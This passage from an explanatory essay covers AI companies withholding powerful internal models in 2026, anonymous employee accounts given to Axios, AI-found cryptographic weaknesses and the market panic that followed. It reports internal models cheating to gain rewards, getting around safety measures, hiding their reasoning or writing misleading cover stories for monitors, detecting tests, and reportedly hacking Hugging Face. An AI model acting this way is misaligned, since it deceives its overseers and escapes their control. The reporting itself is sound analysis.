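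However, a proof shows what a model can do at its best, not how often it fails. If a company tried a thousand famous problems and published ten solutions, readers wouldn't see the 990 failures. A proof also doesn't show how much the computing cost or how much a mathematician helped.

These proofs are not a reliable measure of how far unreleased models are ahead of public ones, since a public model might have found some of them with the same computing power and expert guidance. Testing a public model on the same problems now wouldn't settle this, because it may have learned the published proofs. Researchers would need new problems of similar difficulty and access to both models.

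Unreleased models also caused visible harm. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported several such incidents, including one in July in which OpenAI models inadvertently hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

### What employees told Axios

On 24 November, the news site Axios published Mills's report that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates told Mills that the unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones and were difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

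Some of the sources thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. People inside and outside the companies also debated whether future frontier models should stay internal permanently. Some employees feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

The sources said that models trained by trial and error learn to get rewards by cheating, including by getting around safety measures. They also said the models had become harder to monitor. Developers monitor a model partly by reading the reasoning it writes out before it answers, but according to the sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

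OpenAI's spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold models back even at a cost. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of a recent model's training so it could improve security. In the replies Mills quotes, neither company denied having much stronger models.

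The report supports the suspicion that companies are holding back stronger systems, which the mathematical results had already made clear, but not the belief that they have a finished superintelligence. Mills wrote that internal models had yet to far surpass people in virtually every field. Readers who saw only the headline could easily have missed this.

The claims about deception are more important and much harder to check. Mills's sources were anonymous, and outsiders could not examine the tests they described. Two dozen people from companies with thousands of employees are also too few to show how common their view was, and worried employees have more reason to talk to a journalist than contented ones. Still, a group that large is harder to dismiss than the two anonymous sources behind the Q* story. Some of what they said also matched what the companies had published, such as Anthropic's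 account of reckless actions by early versions of Mythos Preview.

### The cryptographic weaknesses

A week later, people began to suspect that AI had broken the encryption that protects banks, messages and passwords. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes earlier rumours that a model was close to solving P versus NP, a mathematical problem with implications for encryption. Then the public learned of two separate discoveries within three days, and many people confused them.

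Anthropic published the first report on 30 November. Its unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on some post-quantum cryptography, new methods designed to withstand future quantum computers. Independent cryptographers examined the work and concluded that the attack was not practical.

The second discovery was secret. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other agencies announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but that the NSA separately urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods. Edoardo Persichetti, who has researched cryptography, told Newsweek that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare" (Paoletto,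 *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

Both messages could be true, although they sounded contradictory. A weakness that only a government with enormous computing power could exploit would endanger military secrets without putting anyone's savings at risk. Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said something similar the next day. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that he called the discovery new and valid, expected it to remain a matter of national security, and told people not to worry about their bank accounts. His agency had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels.

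On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses were mathematical, had always existed, did not affect the new US post-quantum standards, and were not an immediate threat to the public. They also said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government. They did not name the algorithms, publish their methods or give exact dates for the discoveries. Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that outsiders also didn't know whether the discoveries broke any algorithm completely or only weakened the assumptions behind it.

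In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the privacy and security researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026) collected specialists' attempts to work out the rest. The programmer Filippo Valsorda studied which algorithms the NSA wanted removed and inferred that the discovery might be an attack on elliptic curves, a common basis for digital signatures. Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on security, had heard from a source he trusted that one widely used elliptic curve was "broken", but warned that cryptographers use the word differently from most people. They may call a method broken when an attack is faster than it should be, even if the attack would still take impossibly long. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had received an official briefing and advised people to assume that both elliptic curves and RSA, another common method, were affected. Rob Joyce, formerly of the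 NSA, thought people were reading too much into the warnings.

*NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, cited anonymous sources in reporting that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had paused AI research on cryptography at the NSA's request. One source said Anthropic's pause had begun in October. If a discovery prompted the pause, the government had known about it for at least a month before the public heard anything.

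The table separates what the companies announced from what people learned in other ways.

| Subject | What companies disclosed | What leaked or came from anonymous sources | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Test results, the reason for withholding it and the start of internal use | Its existence, in March | Some repaired software flaws and the attacks published in July |
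| Mathematical results | The proofs and the use of unreleased models | Rumours about P versus NP | The proofs, but not the models' failures |
| Safety of unreleased models | General warnings and new safety requirements | Employees' fears and reports of models hiding their reasoning | Very little |
| Cryptographic weaknesses | That they existed and did not affect the new US standards | The pauses in research | Nothing directly, though a British agency called the discovery valid |

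### How markets and the public reacted

Bitcoin fell by almost 14% on 3 December, the day after the agencies' warning, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Bitcoin tumbles nearly 14% as encryption alert dents sentiment* (2026). MarketWatch's *Cybersecurity stocks jump and bitcoin slumps* (2026) reported that shares in cybersecurity companies rose sharply. Bitcoin owners had particular reason to worry, because they authorise payments with signatures based on elliptic curves, and anyone who could forge those signatures could take their money.

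The price could fall that far even if most traders expected bitcoin to survive. If they expected it to become worthless once someone could forge its signatures, and nothing else had changed, a 14% fall would correspond to a 14% chance of someone gaining that ability. Some traders may not have believed in the danger and sold only because they expected others to panic.

The companies' statement did not immediately restore confidence. Bitcoin rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 around the time they published it, but lost the gain by mid-afternoon, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). By Monday 7 December, the price was back above $48,000 after falling as low as $41,000, according to International Business Times' *Bitcoin Plunged as AI Threat Sparked Crypto Sell-Off* (2026). The statement may have helped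 over the weekend, but prices often recover after a panic anyway.

Officials were worried about how the public would react. An American official told Axios, "People don't need to hoard food. The world is not ending." Johnson described an "information vacuum" that people online had filled with increasingly dire speculation, including fears that banks and much of the internet would be vulnerable within days or weeks. Yet experts consulted for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) had already said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

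Traders and people who post about encryption are a poor guide to what the general public thought. The AP-NORC and Quinnipiac polls of September 2026 came before Mills's report and the encryption scare, so they can't show whether either made people more suspicious. To find out, pollsters would have to repeat their earlier questions and add one about what people think AI companies are still hiding. The September resignation and warnings had hardly changed what Americans expected from AI in daily life, but a scare about bank accounts concerns daily life much more directly than a forecast of extinction does.

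### Whether admitting a secret calms people

When a company admits it is withholding a model, it confirms the suspicions of people who thought it had one. Someone who believed the company was hiding a superintelligence may feel vindicated, even if the admitted model is much weaker. But a person who had assumed the worst may be relieved to learn what the secret is. The timing of an admission also affects how much it reveals about the company's honesty.

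Suppose a woman thinks a company is equally likely to be candid or secretive. She also thinks a candid company would announce a withheld model before anyone leaked it 80% of the time, and a secretive one 20% of the time. If the company announces the model before a leak, her estimate of the probability that it is candid should rise from 50% to 80%.

After a leak, even a secretive company has little to gain by staying silent. If 95% of candid companies and 80% of secretive ones would then admit that the model exists, an admission should raise an observer's estimate that the company is candid only from 50% to about 54%.

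Anthropic announced Mythos Preview after the March leak, and the two companies explained the cryptographic weaknesses three days after the government revealed that something was wrong, so neither announcement was strong evidence of candour. This judgement may be unfair to the two companies, because they had consulted the government about what to disclose and when, and may not have been free to speak earlier.

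In the experiment on secret diplomacy, people minded secrecy less when it was meant to protect sensitive information, which is the reason both companies gave. Anthropic's earlier behaviour fits its explanation. It published the details of its July attacks, which threatened no system in use, but kept secret the later discoveries, which did affect such systems.

The companies could have calmed some people by naming the methods that were still safe, but this would also have helped attackers. If specialists suspected three methods and the companies cleared two, everyone would know to look for the weakness in the third. Even without the details, a rival's researchers, or their AI, could then concentrate on finding it. The companies' silence about a particular method was therefore poor evidence that the method was broken.

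### What outside inspection could add

If companies kept their best models internal permanently, as some people in the industry have proposed, the public could no longer check a rumour about a hidden model by waiting for its release. Mills mentions that companies might let customers benefit from such models through products for science and business. The public would then see some of the models' results but could never test the models themselves.

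Inspectors could fill part of the gap. Government organisations and other outside groups already tested Mythos Preview before Anthropic announced it. Whitehouse's confirmation in December made it much less likely that the companies had invented or exaggerated their discovery. But his agency had relied on classified information from the United States, and he couldn't say which algorithms were involved. People who distrust intelligence agencies had little reason to trust him more than the companies.

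Soghoian argues that independent cryptographers should receive briefings and be free to talk about them, and that NIST, the American standards agency, should speak for the government instead of the NSA, which he describes as generally mistrusted. As he understands it, the people who knew about the discoveries had promised to keep them secret, so the specialists whom the public might have believed could not reassure anyone. The NSA, by contrast, is considering rules that would give it the first look at any important AI discovery in codebreaking. These rules could keep dangerous methods from criminals, but they would also give people reason to suspect the government as well as the companies. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that Americans already have little confidence in either political party to manage AI.

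Inspectors can sometimes confirm an ability without learning how it works. A cryptographer could create a new pair of keys, give the company only the public one, and ask it to work out the private one. If the company succeeded, she would know that its attack was real. She would have to keep the result confidential, though, since announcing it would reveal which encryption method was weak. The test wouldn't work for an attack that reduces the time needed from a trillion years to a billion, so she would have to study the mathematics herself.

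Confirming that a company has nothing worse is much harder. An inspector who asks for a list of models has to trust that it is complete, and testing a model may not reveal its most dangerous ability, particularly if the model detects the test. The inspector could compare the list with records of the company's computer use, because training a frontier model takes far more computing power than a company could easily overlook. If the records accounted for nearly all of the company's computing power, little would be left for training a large secret model. They would not rule out a secret discovery like those of December, which researchers made with models the companies already had.
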